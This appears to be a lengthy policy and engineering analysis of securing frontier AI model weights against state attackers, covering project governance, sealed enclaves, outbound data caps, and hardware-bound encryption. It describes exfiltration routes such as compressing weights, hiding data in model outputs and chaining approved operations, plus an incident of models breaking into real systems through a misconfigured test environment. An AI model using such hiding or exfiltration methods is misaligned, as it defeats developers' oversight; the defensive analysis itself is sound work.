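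Outsiders can't check the most striking of these claims, since the sources are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted. The recommendations are less drastic than the diagnosis. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some in government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project from day to day. The two would have one department, probably Energy, supervise it at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems, and the chain of command. Private developers would still build the models. The government would pay for security, which investors have little reason to fund, and investors would earn returns from any models the project could safely sell.

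Both texts make a good case that securing weights against state attackers takes powers and knowledge that only a state has, but they don't establish that the state must own the project to use them. An agency can vet a private company's staff, and a legislature can punish leaks of the company's weights. Ladish favours this kind of mixture because he thinks the government has the best attackers but technology companies employ most of the best defenders. He warns that simply handing the problem to the government would be a "recipe for disaster".

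### The price is too high

Strict security slows research, but Aschenbrenner thinks the loss is worth accepting. In his view, American developers are better off working at 90 per cent of their speed and keeping all of their lead than working at full speed while China steals everything.

The arithmetic supports him only if security slows American developers fairly little. Suppose they would make 100 units of progress without added security, and Chinese developers would make 60 by themselves. If China steals everything, the American lead is zero. If security stops the theft but slows American progress by 10 per cent, the lead is 30. At 40 per cent the lead is zero again, and above that the US would have done better to let the theft happen. These numbers are invented, but in general security is worthwhile as long as the progress lost is smaller than the lead it protects. This assumes that China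 would otherwise steal everything. If it would steal less, only a smaller slowdown would be justified. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts a large slowdown in both safety and capabilities research, which is a problem for people who want secure weights mainly for safety.

Harris and Harris also accept that strict screening would directly trade technical skill for security. A senior researcher at a leading American developer told them that well over half of such researchers come from abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. Their list of basic measures for a project on this scale includes constant monitoring of staff and inspection of personal phones. They admit that such measures invade privacy and frustrate researchers, and they expect constitutional obstacles too.

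Concentration of power would remain an objection even if security cost nothing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, tentatively opposes a single project. With no competitors, the project would have far more resources than any one developer has now, and no rival would have the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, partly because several projects would have to share one president's attention.

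Forethought's worst case is a coup. A small group could give the project's AI systems a hidden loyalty to itself, and few outsiders would have the expertise to find it. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to the models, but these would be policies that the project's leaders might later reverse, whereas a rival developer is harder to get rid of. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* raises similar worries and is deliberately one-sided, but it grants that scattered development could make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

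Centralising might not improve security. A single project would give attackers fewer systems to target and have more money for defence, but Forethought expects it to provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If three developers held equally good models and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights over two years, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent. By this rough calculation, a single project would be less secure only if provocation pushed its own risk above that level. The true threshold is probably lower, because states run only a handful of OC5 operations and would have to divide them among three targets. Forethought's critics add that several projects are only as safe as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who might talk. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep weights from minor thieves than from China, which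 would have the strongest motive to respond.

Aschenbrenner argues that concern about concentrated power favours state control. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will be the most powerful weapon in the world, he thinks the radical proposal is to leave it with a company's chief executive. Courts, elections and the duty of officers to refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and he doesn't think AI companies' special governance arrangements have a comparable record. This is a good argument against unsupervised companies but a weaker one for a single government project, because the institutions he trusts also rely on rival centres of power outside the government.

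Harris and Harris worry that secrecy would concentrate power, because a project has to keep the group that makes important decisions small to prevent leaks. They suggest borrowing safeguards from the nuclear chain of command, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions. They would also let overseers speak directly to researchers, so that managers can't filter what officials hear. These safeguards would have to be in place before the project needed them, and they concede that no one has experience designing oversight for such a project.

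The objection that partnership gives the government too much power applies mainly to the most involved forms of partnership. An agency gains little control over competing developers by briefing them on their attackers, but much more by owning the building where their weights are stored. Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them, which is close to what advocates of partnership want. But at the cost Nevo expects, the government might build only one full-scale SL5 facility, and every American developer that needed it would keep its best model there. The developers might remain separate companies but would all depend on the government to house their models.

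### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few practical questions. The pessimists doubt that anyone can confine weights while people use them, while the other camps think some arrangement of buildings, chips or restricted access will do it. Every camp has to say whether an employer can vet its staff closely enough to find a recruited spy. Putting the state in charge requires competent governments, and a partnership requires them to be willing as well. The time and money needed will decide whether security against state attackers could arrive soon enough to matter. The last question is whether a private company could work under these security rules and still do the research that makes its weights valuable.

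## Whether weights can be used in a sealed facility without getting out

There are good, established methods for protecting stored weights. A developer can encrypt them, split the key between several people and lock the drives in a vault. Weights are harder to protect in use, because chips have to hold them in usable form and send answers back to whoever asked. This is the situation pessimists mean when they say that nobody can protect a file in use for two years. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes to use the weights only in a few sealed places and tightly restrict the data that can leave.

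### From the outer network inwards

The outermost layer is the air-gapped network on which staff train, study and use the protected models. It can cover several sites, including offices in places like San Francisco, as long as every room with access to it meets the same building rules. A developer could therefore keep its researchers in a city and its chips elsewhere.

An air gap keeps attackers from connecting directly, but data, software, spare parts and people still have to go in. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attackers' routes. For incoming data, the Task Force requires a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen everything there and quarantine whatever looks hostile, and people review some or all of the quarantined items. Reliable detection is still an open problem, so a developer should expect something hostile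 to get in eventually and make sure the inner layers work even then.

The Standard divides a site into Red Zones, where staff may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure. It has no windows unless a safety code requires one, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. At least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where staff leave sensitive material out, and within 15 where staff lock it in approved containers.

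Shielding guards against side-channel attacks that read a computer's radio signals or power use. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. Red Zones need metal shielding against radio signals and equipment that smooths the power supply, and racks that process protected weights need a second shield that meets an NSA specification. The Task Force hasn't decided how strong the rack shielding must be, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. If Harris and Harris are right about how well some states read such emissions, a developer could follow the published specifications and still leak information.

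Any traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". If one maker's firmware or key handling has a flaw, the other device still protects the traffic. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of breaking each device, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking both. A state that has tampered with both suppliers has much better odds, because its successes are not independent. Using two devices also makes the link less reliable, because each has to block traffic when it fails, so a fault in either one cuts the link. The Task Force lists back-up arrangements among its open questions.

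The weights stay in weight enclaves within this network. Each enclave sits in a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Enclaves contain only the systems that need the raw weights, which are used for training, fine-tuning, inference, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). No program runs there until staff have tested it and signed it cryptographically. Researchers can't open an interactive coding session in an enclave, though many of them work that way all day, so they have to write code outside and wait for it to be tested and signed. Experiments that a protected model designs and runs itself take place in confined machines on the wider network.

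Signing every program does not fully protect the weights, because an attacker who controls the host computer might still leak them by running approved operations in an unintended order. The defenses against this are in the chips.

### How many copies there are

An enclave protects only the copies inside it. Nevo lists extra, less secure copies as one way to bypass a main security system, and a widely used model has many copies. Each group of chips that answers users' questions needs a complete copy in memory. Others are in long-term storage, in backups, and on the machines where staff run tests and experiments. Some are outside the developer's own systems, with partners that host the model. Anthropic requires such partners to apply controls equivalent to its own, according to its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards.

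Training creates more copies of the weights. Developers save checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy months of work. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, notes that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A developer that saved one a day for 90 days and deleted none would have 90 copies, and the last few would be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

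A developer can establish how many copies of its weights it holds, though outsiders can't easily do so. It would list every storage system, server, backup and partner that can read the weights, then check whether the work done at each one needs the raw file. Often it doesn't, and the developer could give those staff an interface instead, delete old checkpoints and move the remaining copies into enclaves. Encrypted copies are harmless without their key, so the developer would also need to count every place where the key can be used to decrypt them.

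Anthropic's two-party control shows how this can work for people. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The rule doesn't cover servers, which load weights automatically, so a developer needs a separate count for machines. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have centralised records of all its critical development work by January 2027. Such records would make a count much easier to keep up to date, though no count will find a copy that a thief has already made.

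### The cap on outbound data

Weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so the Task Force limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. Hardware enforces the limit, so malicious software inside the enclave can't raise it. The limit applies only to outbound data, so new code and training data can go in quickly.

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that file takes about 93 days over a link that carries 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits. Even the slowest of these links is fast for text, carrying about 62,500 tokens a second at 16 bits each, or roughly 47,000 words.

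A thief doesn't have to send the whole file, however. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that an attacker could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, cutting the time needed for theft from months to days. A thief can compress weights more than an ordinary user because the compressed copy doesn't have to run quickly, and any damage can be repaired later with some further training. The researchers tested small models and extrapolated to larger ones, so the upper figure is uncertain. Their factors also assume weights stored at 16 bits. The file in the example is already stored at 8, so its compression factors would be half as large.

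| Speed of the link | Full file (1 terabyte) | After 16-fold compression | After 100-fold compression | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days | 44 hours | 62,500 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds | 625 million |

The Task Force describes the cap as protection that holds "even if attempts go undetected". That is true only of a very slow link. The informal definition of state-proof requires the weights to stay secure for two years, and in that time a 1-megabit link can carry nearly eight copies of the full file. To prevent the theft of even one copy, the developer would have to set the cap at about 127 kilobits a second, a little over twice the speed of an old dial-up modem. That allows about 7,900 tokens a second. If the thief can compress the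 file 16-fold, the cap has to fall to 16 kilobits and about 1,000 tokens a second. The Task Force leaves the choice of threshold to later work. At any speed that suits a busy research company, the cap mainly gives the developer time to notice the theft.

The extra time helps more if the developer is good at detecting theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance of catching the thief every day. If that chance is 2 per cent, an invented figure, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 15 per cent of the time, one who needs 12 days 79 per cent, and one who needs 44 hours 96 per cent. Compression greatly raises the thief's chance of success by shortening the theft, so a developer that sets its cap by the size of the uncompressed file will set it much too high.

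Recent incidents show that a network can be open while the people who depend on it think it is closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests because someone had misconfigured a contractor's test environment, leaving it open to the internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, says that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident was in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. At 1 megabit a second, the full weights file would take about three months to leave. Nobody was stealing weights in these incidents, and a single narrow exit from an enclave is much easier to watch than a contractor's test system.

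### Hidden messages, hand luggage and busy researchers

A careful thief would hide stolen weights in the model's ordinary answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a compromised server can pick words that encode the data while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes using a separate server to check whether the model would really have given those answers. The checking server needs little contact with the machines it checks, so a developer could keep it almost isolated. The scheme detects hidden messages but does not block them, and its designers say it isn't enough on its own.

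*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that a defender can apply after every answer without the risk of a false alarm building up over time. On all four models tried, the test quickly caught thieves who did not know the random numbers used to choose the model's tokens. Some thieves who knew those numbers and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection over 250 answers.

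At that rate, bulk theft is impractical. A thief who hid 0.03 bits in every token on a full 1-megabit link would need about 135 years to send the full file, and 2.7 years even after 100-fold compression. But the cap hardly slows the theft of an encryption key. A 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, which the same link carries in a fraction of a second. The Task Force wants large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, and a thief who had copied such a drive would need only the key to decrypt it.

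In the Task Force's design, the thief would then have to get the message out of the wider network, which is also cut off from the outside world. This second barrier gives the design much of its strength. The thief would need a helper in a Red Zone, a compromised link between sites, or a device to carry data out.

Someone who walks out with a drive avoids the cap. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their analysis for this reason. The Task Force requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them vetted at the highest of its five levels. The cap therefore shifts much of the problem from securing the network to vetting staff and controlling what they carry out. It also does little to protect algorithmic ideas, which are small enough to send out under it.

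Ordinary work will strain the cap too. If a research agent, a copy of the model working by itself, produces 50 tokens a second, a 1-megabit link has room for 1,250 agents, which is not many for a company that wants to automate its research. The Task Force suggests removing the model's private reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only summaries. A protected model could also plan an experiment and leave weaker models outside to carry it out. The developer can instead move the systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but each one adds software that staff have to test and sign, and that an attacker might exploit.

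### What Anthropic has tried

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would cause unusual traffic, which the company can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very hard, even for a thief who had broken into most of its other systems. The announcement doesn't state the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

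Anthropic also said that the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which is useful and suggests that it had lacked a full picture before. In its longer report, Anthropic called the limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. It put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, so the limits are not evidence about OC5.

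Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a February 2026 plan for a mock research environment under extreme security. It would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls at very small scale, to show how much productivity suffered. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on its general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

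On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to measure lost productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need, begun adding them to its own systems, and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". This is the best available sign that a frontier developer thinks sealed operation is worth attempting, but it doesn't show that sealed operation works. Anthropic gave no figure for the lost productivity and mostly postponed the physical controls in its original plan. Inference is also easier to isolate than research, because the software changes less often.

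Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic now signs all the tokens that move through its internal systems. Both are meant to detect tampering with a model, and so far the signing has caught one rare and harmless fault. The work is also relevant to theft, because a developer that can trace every answer to a known model can more easily spot extra data in an answer.

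### Training across several sites

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that repeatedly pool their corrections to the weights. For the trillion-parameter example, one full set of corrections at 8 bits each is as large as the model. Chips in the same building can exchange that much data quickly, but a single exchange between two buildings through a 1-megabit-per-second cap would take 93 days.

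The Task Force's doubts about training across sites rest on this arithmetic. The Standard suggests a speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Each site would train separately, and a courier would carry the corrections once a day. A 90-day run would then have about 90 exchanges, whereas ordinary training has one at every step. Nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good.

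A developer could ask for an exception to allow a fast encrypted link between two enclaves. But a link fast enough to carry the corrections could also carry the weights, so the cap would not protect that side, and its security would depend entirely on the two encryption devices. If the Task Force learned that such devices can withstand an OC5 attacker, it could relax the rule. If it learned that they can't, the San Francisco offices would also be at risk, because their staff would be working over the same kind of link.

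The alternative is to fit each training run into one site, which limits the run to the power and chips available there and gives a saboteur a single target. For a developer whose next model needs more than its largest site can supply, this may be a bigger drawback than any loss of daily convenience. A trained model doesn't raise the problem, because each site can hold a full copy and work by itself, though each additional copy must be guarded.

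### What ordinary data-centre standards leave out

Developers that want to seal a facility can't simply buy one that meets a recognised standard. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogues, ISO 27001 and the SOC 2 audits common among software companies, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for the places they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training. Several of the gaps it found match parts of the Task Force's draft.

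| Gap | Why AI training is different | What the Task Force requires |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Most data moves between chips inside the building, so inspecting traffic at the edge misses most of it. | Encryption between chips, and a cap where data leaves the enclave |
| Management systems | The systems that start, update and schedule machines can spread one break-in across a whole cluster. | Chips that reject firmware the maker hasn't signed; for other parts, existing government rules |
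| Checkpoints | Each one is a recovery tool and a portable copy of the model. | Enclaves for protected weights, and encrypted drives for large transfers |
| Monitoring | Normal tools may not keep up with the traffic, and a pause to investigate wastes expensive computing time. | A cap in hardware as a limit if monitoring fails |
| Stray emissions | Standards rarely ask for enough protection outside classified sites. | Shielded rooms and racks |

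The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI, which is close to the method the Task Force used a month later. It also wants developers to treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems, and to write plans for incidents such as weight theft or a poisoned checkpoint. Its comparison covers only single-owner data centres that train models, so it leaves out inference, the stage when weights are in use for longest and customers eventually become involved.

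Comer, of RAND, and Young (2026) propose a more radical approach to such a building in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Using a method from safety engineering, they start with the losses an organisation must avoid and work back to the design. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", and they would treat the site as something like a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people on site. It would run intermittently and tolerate delay.

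This criticism applies to any overlay on an ordinary catalogue of controls, including the Task Force's. A building whose software never changes gives an attacker far fewer openings than one where staff sign new code every day. Unchanging software would suit a finished model that answers batches of questions, and perhaps one long training run, but hardly a research team that wants to run new experiments every day. The enclave is a compromise that keeps a short list of approved programs near the weights and puts the experiments outside. Comer and Young presented design decisions and no test results, so there is no evidence yet on which approach would withstand an attacker longer.

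### What a pilot would have to show

Anthropic's prototypes measured inconvenience. A pilot that bore on state-proof security would have to measure leakage as well, under conditions close to real use:

- Researchers do several months of normal work behind a cap that the developer fixed beforehand. If they keep asking for a higher cap, the size of the increase is one of the results.
- The developer plants a dummy model in the enclave, and a skilled team that already controls some machines inside tries to get it out. The team may compress the file, hide it in answers and send it slowly.
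- The developer's own count of copies goes to an independent team, which searches for any that the count missed.
- Another team tries to carry a drive out, or to swap one while a courier is moving it between sites.
- Specialists with government equipment stand outside the shielded rooms and try to read what the machines are doing.

Slow theft is the hardest part to test. A thief who used only 1 per cent of a 1-megabit link would need 25 years to take the full 1-terabyte file, which is too long for any pilot. Engineers could instead plant a 1-gigabyte dummy file, which would take about nine days to steal at the same rate. They could repeat the attempt many times and count how often the monitors caught it. Extending the results to a terabyte would still mean assuming that the daily chance of being caught stays the same after the first nine days.

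## Whether weights can be bound to the hardware that runs them

Thicker walls around a sealed facility don't protect model weights while couriers carry drives between sites, or if an attacker takes over a computer inside. Hardware-bound weights are meant to address both risks. The developer keeps the file encrypted everywhere except inside approved chips, so a stolen copy can't be used on other hardware.

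### From encrypted file to answer

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do the heavy arithmetic. Each group of accelerators works with an ordinary processor, the host, which loads data and queues up work. Without hardware binding, an attacker who controls the host can generally get at whatever the accelerators hold. With it, the process runs like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, a separate guarded system that decides which chips may have it.
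2. When an accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware (its built-in software) carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The accelerator signs that record with a private key of its own. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, fuses this key into its Blackwell chips at the factory, where no software or host can read it. The signed record is the attestation.
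4. The key service checks the signature and compares the record with its list of approved chips and code. If everything matches, it sends the key over a channel that only that accelerator can decrypt.
5. The accelerator locks the host out of part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights there.
6. It computes the answer and encrypts it, and only then lets the host touch that memory again.

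This is a form of confidential computing. Engineers call the area that the host can't read a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

A thief who copies the encrypted disk gets a terabyte of what looks like random noise, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess. The developer can also make a stolen copy permanently unreadable, which it can't do with unencrypted weights, by re-encrypting its own copies under a new key and destroying the old one. This works only if nobody has copied the old key, which is a good argument for RAND's rule that SL5 keys should have no back-up route.

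A competent thief would therefore go after the key service, or the staff who maintain its list. An employee who could add programs to that list could add one that receives the weights and writes them out. The SL5 Task Force wants two people to approve sensitive operations on keys as well as on weights.

The developer also depends on the chip maker's security. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware that every chip accepts. A key service that accepts only approved firmware versions, rather than any with a valid signature, would reject the forged firmware unless it could also falsify the record that the chip signs.

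### What the Standard asks of a chip

| Requirement | What the chip must do | Whom it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Hold a unique identity key from the factory, store keys where the host can't reach them, and verify its own firmware at start-up | Someone with a fake chip or altered firmware |
| Memory isolation | Shut the host out of its memory by itself, with no override for the host's administrator | An attacker who controls the server |
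| Encrypted links | Authenticate other accelerators directly and encrypt everything they exchange | Someone who taps the connections between chips |
| Tamper protection | Detect physical attack wherever data is unencrypted, and possibly erase the data | Someone who can handle the chip |
| Authorised code only | Check a signature on all code, down to the small routines that make up a workload | Someone who plants a program |

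Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and their memory, because a chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The Task Force lets each developer choose the mechanism based on its assessment of the threat. It also wants manufacturers to guard against tampering during design and production, since anyone who altered a chip in the factory could install a back door that bypasses all the other protections.

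Before accepting a delivery, the developer has to test a sample of chips for working isolation, valid attestation and rejection of unsigned firmware. This is a good way to check the design but a poor way to detect sabotage. If an attacker had altered one chip in every 1,000, a random sample of 50 would include an altered chip about 5 per cent of the time. The developer would need to test about 3,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including one, and the test would still have to detect the alteration.

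### When permitted steps leak together

Signature checks control which programs may run but not the order in which they run. A model's answer takes a very large number of small operations, and the host decides what to queue next. An attacker who controls the host could therefore string together approved operations that end by sending out the weights. For example, one operation could copy the weights into a buffer, and another could send out the buffer's contents. The Task Force calls this a composition attack and finds that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

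The number of combinations makes this hard to check. With 100 approved operations, there are 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples. The Standard names two remedies. In one, the accelerator's firmware allows operations only in an approved order. The Task Force points to a 2024 research design that does this and also removes the need to trust the host processor. That design was for Huawei's Ascend chips, so an American developer would have to persuade its own supplier to build something similar.

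The other remedy is to combine many operations into a few large programs, verify that none of them leaks by itself or in combination with the others, and forbid everything else. With five such programs, engineers have only 25 ordered pairs to check. The developer can do this without the chip maker's help, but its engineers may have a lot of extra work.

Both remedies suit repetitive work. A finished model performs much the same operations for every token, so a short list of approved operations could stay in use for months. The remedies suit interpretability research much less well, because researchers keep changing what they compute and their purpose is to read out the model's internal workings. The Task Force lists the feasibility of both remedies, for research and for ordinary use, as an open question.

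### Where Blackwell depends on its host

Blackwell already has some of the features the Standard specifies. It has a fused identity key and can encrypt the links among up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA reports that inference runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed with the protection on. That is the company's own best case, but it suggests that speed is no longer the main objection to confidential computing.

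The Task Force found two large gaps. Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment in the host processor for memory isolation and code verification, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to control both. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise to protect data from someone who can open the server.

Buyers also have trouble finding out exactly what they are getting. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the system together from scattered documents and experiments, with reasoned speculation where direct information was missing. A developer relying on the design to protect its weights would want more complete information, and a large enough customer could perhaps get it under a confidentiality agreement.

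### What cheap equipment did

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and observed the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. SC Media reports that this made the attack possible.

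The TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system, but the attack takes about three minutes. TEE.fail worked against Intel's and AMD's newest protections because it works on the current type of memory, whereas two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type.

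The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. NVIDIA anchors its attestation in the Intel or AMD environment, so the keys also let the researchers defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it.

This is a serious failure for hardware-bound weights, and it happens at the fourth step of the process. A key service that accepted the false attestation would send the key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could copy the decrypted weights without having to read them out of an accelerator. If the service accepted any genuine chip of the right model, the attacker could buy a server and extract that server's keys in private. A developer can prevent that version of the attack by registering each of its own chips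 and releasing the key only to them. The attacker would then have to reach one of those machines.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, although both published advisories. This is consistent with commercial threat models, which exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is defensible for a company selling to ordinary cloud customers, but a design meant to withstand state attackers needs to cover physical attacks. RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford the device, and an OC5 operation has up to a million times that attacker's budget.

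The hardest part for the attacker is reaching the server. In a weight enclave, that would mean getting past guards, two-person rules and escorts, or tampering with the equipment before delivery. Hardware binding and a sealed room therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because the encryption protects a stolen drive and the room keeps people away from the memory sockets. An insider who maintains servers undermines both layers, so a developer shouldn't multiply their odds of failure as if they were independent. Partners' data centres are harder to secure. There the developer most needs chips that keep out the building's own staff, but those staff have the physical access that commercial chips aren't designed to resist.

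The 2025 attacks all targeted the host's memory, and reading an accelerator's memory directly is probably harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft by Guo and Tomlinson of NIST and its AI centre CAISI, explains that an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the chip, while the host's memory is in separate modules. An eavesdropper would presumably have to open the package, which an OC5 laboratory may well be able to do. The Standard includes tamper protection for this reason.

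Guo and Tomlinson also describe weaknesses that need no such access. Memory left uncleared after a job can expose one customer's data to the next. Researchers have also used rapid, repeated memory operations to corrupt models on graphics chips, making the models much less accurate. This is sabotage rather than theft, but SL5 is supposed to prevent both.

### Whether newer chips change this

NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, was in production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. The platform extends the protected area from eight accelerators to a rack of 72, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data connection. This encryption meets much of the Standard's requirement for encrypted links.

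The rack-sized confidential computing environment in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 still depends on a trustworthy host, though NVIDIA now makes that host. According to NVIDIA, its Vera processor supports confidential computing, which the previous processor, Grace, did not. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that an NVIDIA representative said in a briefing that this feature makes the rack-sized environment possible.

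Nvidia's Vera processor may help because one company can design both halves of the attestation together, without waiting for Intel or AMD to repair the processors that anchor it. TEE.fail was an attack on their processors, so it is not evidence that Vera is broken. But Vera also keeps its working memory in separate, replaceable modules, so a buyer would need to know how well its encryption holds up when someone is watching the traffic between processor and memory. Encrypting more connections does not settle this, because the Intel and AMD memory was encrypted too.

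A bigger protected area also has more parts to verify. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA said that attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system is a challenge in itself. Training a frontier model takes many of these rack-sized systems, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted to let a rack with one failed check join the run anyway.

VentureBeat describes AMD's competing rack, Helios, as an open-standards alternative. Openness makes it easier to mix suppliers and inspect the specifications, but a shared standard doesn't guarantee that the accelerator can block access from its own host, which is what matters for SL5. Guo and Tomlinson observe that some model developers increasingly design their own chips, as Google has done with its Tensor Processing Units. These companies can write SL5 features into their chips' specifications if they are willing to give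 up some speed or chip area.

### What a government could add

Nevo wants CISA or CAISI to run test sites for AI hardware. This is the most convincing of the hardware proposals because in 2025 a university team with a cheap device broke protections that three large companies were selling. A government laboratory could test new chips before developers bought them, with equipment and knowledge closer to those of an OC5 attacker, and could see design documents that a manufacturer wouldn't publish. But foreign companies and governments buy the same processors, so an intelligence agency that found a flaw would have a reason to keep it secret and use it. Test sites run by a civilian agency with a duty to tell the manufacturer about flaws would therefore be more useful to developers than a laboratory that answered only to the NSA.

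The value of the anti-tamper technology that the US government has withheld is harder to judge. Nevo would bring it to manufacturers partly through federal research grants for small businesses. He also wants publicly funded work on secure AI hardware to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the stage at which engineers have tested components in realistic conditions. Foreign laboratories can soon obtain any mass-market chip and take apart whatever is built into it. Agencies could avoid much of that risk by fitting the technology to servers or racks at a few guarded sites instead of to chips. This wouldn't protect the cores, but it might well have caught someone inserting a device beside the memory.

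Purchasing power is the weakest of the three if it means only the government's own orders, since cloud companies and AI developers buy far more accelerators than any agency does. Purchasing rules can have a wider effect. Federal rules for cloud services already require certified encryption, which gives suppliers a reason to have their products tested. A similar rule requiring accelerator-controlled isolation in AI chips would give every manufacturer the same target and spare any single developer from paying for the feature alone. The rule would have to come early, because chip makers settle these features years before a product ships.

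By October 2026 the government's published work was still mostly advice. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing in general terms, and report that no established standards exist for the security of AI data centres. Knoll, who works for Intel, is drafting guidance with Bartock and Souppaya on confidential computing for cloud workloads (*Hardware-Enabled Security*). At a NIST workshop in July (NIST 2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay on the same day that engineers from Qualcomm and HPE spoke about confidential computation and attestation. Chip makers, agencies and the Task Force are therefore in contact, but none of these drafts or talks requires a manufacturer to change a design.

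## Keeping the most capable model sealed and deploying smaller ones

To serve customers, developers put weights in partners' data centres, where hardware binding protects them least. A developer could avoid much of this problem by keeping its most capable model in a weight enclave for research and training, and serving customers with smaller or weaker models trained partly on the stronger model's outputs. Ordinary cloud sites would hold these derivative models at a lower security level, and the developer would accept that a top-tier state attacker might steal one.

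### From the enclave to the customer

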